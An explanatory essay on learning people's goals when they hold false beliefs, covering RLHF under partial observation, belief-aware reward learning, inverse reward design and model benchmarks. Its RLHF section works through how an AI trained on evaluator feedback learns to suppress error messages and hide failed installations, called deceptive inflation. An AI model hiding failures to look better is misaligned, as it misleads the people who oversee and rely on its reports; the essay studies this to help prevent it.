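Some cases are easier because the person would not object. The household robot in *MindHelper* (2026) says nothing about a person's false belief until the belief hinders them. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This contradicts nothing he has asked for, and he can see at once whether the robot guessed right.

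### When people judge what they only partly see

Most people who teach goals to today's language models do it by judging outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward to their choices with the same exponential rule as T-REX, and developers train the AI to earn that reward. These people can have false beliefs too, but about what the AI did.

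*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The AI can then stop, or try to install a second package, CUDA, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator would rather know about it.

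If a log shows only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks these equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the evaluator values such a log at −2. An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure raises the evaluator's valuation by 2. If the installation works half the time, the averages are as follows.

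| What the AI does | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last row. In general, if hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of r, the AI learns to hide failures whenever the evaluator assigns a probability below 5/(5 + r) to a hidden failure. Here r = 1, so the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure to prevent this.

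Lang and colleagues turn this into a general result. The *overestimation error* E⁺ of a policy is the average amount by which its results look better than they are, counting zero when they look worse. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the reverse. If J is the policy's true value and J_obs its value as the evaluator sees it, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than the truly best policy and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the best policy and is actually worse. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

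If the policy that RLHF selects is not truly the best, and the best one does not look best, then deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must occur. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so J_obs − J, which equals E⁺ − E⁻, is larger for it. Then either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification because J is also lower. The proof assumes that what the AI does fully determines what the evaluator sees.

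Overjustification is easier to recognise in people, such as a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next week's. In a second software example, a successful installation does not appear in the log unless the AI switches on long messages that the evaluator dislikes. If the evaluator sees no message and assumes that nothing happened, the AI learns to produce the long messages. If the evaluator assumes the installation succeeded, the AI learns to skip it and still get the credit.

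Making the evaluator more suspicious therefore doesn't solve the problem. If the installation in the CUDA example works only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. The same evaluator correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so the AI learns to make an attempt that nearly always fails.

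If evaluators knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, their average judgement would be right and the problem would disappear. But training keeps changing the policy, so an evaluator who was about suspicious enough at the start can be far too trusting once the AI has learnt to hide errors.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator thought had happened

The remedy is similar to the one for Driver One, which was to work out what he expected and interpret his choice accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) reports that people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounts for this mistake can infer that the people like grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

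Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by a list of features, such as how scary a story is. The evaluator attaches a weight R to each feature. The true value of a piece of behaviour and the score the evaluator gives it are then

true value = Σ (true strength of feature) × R

score = Σ (strength the evaluator believes) × R

The learner uses the second equation to find the weights and puts them into the first. Suppose Driver One gives the shortcut a score of 9 and the detour a score of 8. He believes the shortcut has a 0.9 chance of ending in a delivery, so 0.9G = 9 and G − c = 8, which gives G = 10 and c = 2. The true chance is 0.5, so the shortcut is worth 5 and the detour 8, and the learner takes the detour. If the learner assumed that his scores reflected the true odds, it would solve 0.5G = 9 instead. It would then infer that a delivery is worth 18 and the detour carries a penalty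 of 10, and it would take the shortcut.

This requires the learner to know the list of features, their true strengths in any behaviour and the strengths the evaluator believes they have. Even then, the scores may not determine the true values. They do if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believed were present in something they scored. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. Completeness is also necessary unless the learner can rule out some weights in advance.

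In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four samples of computer code without noticing that one contains a security hole. Because the evaluator believes none of the samples has a hole, the learner can't work out from the scores how much weight to give one. It could choose any weight and still match every score, so it could end up with a reward that favours insecure code. Adding a fifth sample with a hole that the evaluator does notice determines the weight, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole. So people don't have to be right every time, as long as they sometimes recognise each thing that matters and the learner knows when they did.

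The same kind of gap remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI switched off the error messages, so feedback determines only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward that strongly favours success with the messages off fits all the evaluator's feedback, and an AI trained on it learns to hide errors again. Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on four versions of their two software examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. It found the best policy in three versions, one of them by luck, while standard RLHF found it in none.

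When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This result looks more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems about small errors, but the bound on the error grows with the size of the true values, so it too is reassuring only when the stakes are limited.

Nobody could write down everything an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different model if it *covers* the true one. This means that for any weights the evaluator might have, the model can reproduce both the scores and the true values. If the covering model is complete, the learner gets the right answer. But its ambiguity is at least as large as that of the true model, so making it flexible enough to cover every evaluator makes completeness harder to achieve. Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from the internal features of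 a large AI model. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if those features capture the evaluator's mistakes as well as the facts.

### A written objective has a context too

People can also write the reward down themselves instead of judging behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what its author wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to meet grass and dirt on its way to a target, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't give it a sensible value, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

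The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w* is what Alice wants, the probability that she writes the objective w is proportional to

exp(β × true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w produces in the environment she has in mind)

where β measures how good she is at designing objectives. Since that environment contains no lava, rewards that penalise lava explain what she wrote just as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot is left uncertain about lava in particular, which is the right thing to be uncertain about. Computing this exactly is hard, but an approximation works out how a robot would behave under the written objective in the environment Alice had in mind. It then runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

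The robot then takes the route that does best under the worst reward it still considers possible. On test maps with 5% lava, these robots ended up in lava much less often than literal ones. They also avoided squares that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted each square into a known type of terrain. For the literal robots, the program was fairly likely to label at least one square of lava as the target. The other robots had to infer what Alice wanted from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to work out both a suitable reward and how uncertain that reward was.

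This also corrects for a false belief, here about where the robot will work. If Driver One writes an objective that gives one point for every trip by the shortcut, his objective is sensible at his odds as long as the detour costs at least 1. A robot that interprets it at the true odds infers a cost of at least 5. The correct reading is "at least 1", which leaves the choice of road open. Planning for the worst case would be a poor way to choose, because as long as costs above 5 remain possible, the robot takes the shortcut, which is worth 5 whatever the detour costs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related weakness, that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

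### People who are still learning

Driver One never changes his mind, but real people improve as they demonstrate an unfamiliar task. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that people's behaviour while they are still learning can reveal more about their goals than their settled behaviour does.

They illustrate it with two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana. If the buttons become so unreliable that each gives either fruit half the time, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer one, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. A newcomer who doesn't know the buttons are unreliable presses one, gets an apple, and then either presses the same button again or switches. The first press shows nothing about their preferences, but the second shows whether they like apples, provided the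 learner saw which fruit came out first.

The benefit depends on how the system models the person. In a gridworld with 25 possible rewards, a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 demonstrations by a simulated person who was still learning, a system that assumed the person's behaviour was settled gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. However, rehearsal also discards whatever the changes in their behaviour would have revealed.

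The learner didn't need to know exactly how people learn. When it assumed the right general kind of learning but the wrong value for how far people credit an action with later rewards, it usually still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. In the same gridworld, settled experts were more informative than novices when both made few random errors. The novices were all simulated and updated their estimates by textbook rules, which people presumably don't follow.

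### Robots that ask about what is missing

A learner can also look for gaps in the demonstrations and ask about them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care how close the arm gets to the laptop, or may have had too much to think about to control the distance.

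The robot measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. It compares this variation with that in demonstrations from simulated people who do or don't attend to the feature. If the distance to the laptop varies as much as it would for someone who ignored it, the robot reports that it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations. It then uses the new demonstrations to learn about the laptop and the old ones for everything else.

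The simulations started from ten demonstrations that left a gap. Adding up to five demonstrations targeted at that gap improved the learnt reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learnt reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed what it would currently do.

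Most of that difference seems to come from how the robot used the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, the reward got worse even with the explanation. When it applied the special weights in every condition, the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants did not find the explained version less work, and only five of the 12 preferred it, while another five preferred watching the robot. The study also tested an easy case, because the robot always named the right feature and the participants had heard all four goals in advance.

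This method detects neglect but not false beliefs. A driver who makes no random errors and believes the shortcut is nearly always open takes it every time. His choice of road doesn't vary, which is the sign of close attention, so the robot would never ask him about it.

### What to collect besides more demonstrations

Another thousand of Driver One's ordinary trips would only make his log-odds more precise. The following kinds of evidence could narrow down his goal.

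| Evidence | What it adds | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | Lets the learner correct for the belief directly | A few questions per person and topic | People misreport or can't put a number on it |
| Behaviour on tasks with known goals | Shows what people believe and how they plan | Setting up tasks and paying people to do them | The goal may not be the only one, and people may plan differently elsewhere |
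| Behaviour in varied environments | Separates parts of the reward that one environment confuses | Finding or building the environments | Beliefs may be wrong in the same way everywhere |
| A log of what each person saw | Helps reconstruct what they believed and when it changed | Storage and loss of privacy | People overlook things in front of them |
| Judgements after a full investigation | Gives correct feedback on a sample of cases | Expert time | The sample may miss rare failures |

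Asking is the obvious place to start, because it takes little effort and a rough answer is enough for a driver like Driver One. A rough answer might not be enough for a driver whose true detour cost was close to 5, since an error of 0.1 in the answer shifts the inferred cost by 1.

A learner can measure how much Driver One dislikes the detour without estimating his belief, as long as that belief stays the same. In the week when an escort removes the cost of the detour, his log-odds of taking the shortcut fall from +1 to −1, so the detour cost is 2. With 100 escorted trips and 100 unescorted ones, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3. But the comparison measures only the cost that the escort removed, so the learner still can't separate any other dislike of the detour from his beliefs.

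Varied environments don't help if Driver One misjudges every road in the same way. Posting the odds at each junction would avoid this, at least for drivers who read and believe the signs. Recruiting people with different gaps in their knowledge can also help, as it did in Kim and colleagues' language-model experiment, but not with a gap that everyone shares.

When people judge AI output, it may be most useful to also ask them what they think the AI did. Developers can compare the answers with the full record, and any disagreements show where training would reward the AI for how its work appears. Checking everything this fully would take too much effort, so Lang and colleagues point to work on combining a few full checks with many easier judgements.

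### Can language models see past a mistaken request?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people with mistaken beliefs, so they might be able to supply the missing model of human beliefs. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and AI coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents detected the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Some of the flawed instructions merely left something out, so not all of them reflected false beliefs.

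Their benchmark isolates the false beliefs using 390 invented scenarios about software, teaching, culture and personal preferences. In each, someone makes a request based on a mistake. In one scenario, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. A weak model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it blend, while GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go in the pot.

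Ruan and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 on whether they identified the person's belief and whether their solution dealt with the real problem. The table gives averages over the four subjects for the four strongest of the six models.

| Model | Belief, when asked for it alone | Solution, when asked directly | Solution, when told to infer the belief first | The same, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
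|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |

All four models did better when the prompt told them to work out what the person believed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a general instruction to reason step by step gave only 26, so thinking longer does not explain most of the gain. The earlier conversation helped much more, presumably because a single request seldom contains enough evidence to tell one belief from another. The solutions got worse when the researchers supplied beliefs from other people's scenarios.

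These scores don't directly measure how well a model infers goals. A solution must serve the person's goal to score well, but the scenarios usually make that goal fairly clear, and the hard part is spotting the mistake. A language model wrote the scenarios. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models tested, graded the answers, although its grades agreed closely with human experts' grades on a sample of 300. The test left out stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what the best systems can do.

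A model may know that a claim is false and still not correct it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) placed 300 false premises inside routine requests and reports that this framing made models less likely to correct them. Classic false-belief puzzles are a poor guide to such behaviour, since models often already know the puzzles. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models identified the task as a classic false-belief test while reasoning. Its author doubts that this recognition explains their success, because they also improved on other kinds of task.

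Inferring beliefs from behaviour alone, as IRL must, seems harder for these systems than inferring them from words. *MindPower* (2025) tested whether models that process images and text could watch people with false beliefs or unstated goals and work out how to help them. Humans were more accurate overall. Some open models matched or beat them when the scene included dialogue stating what people believed and wanted, but Driver One's log contains no dialogue.
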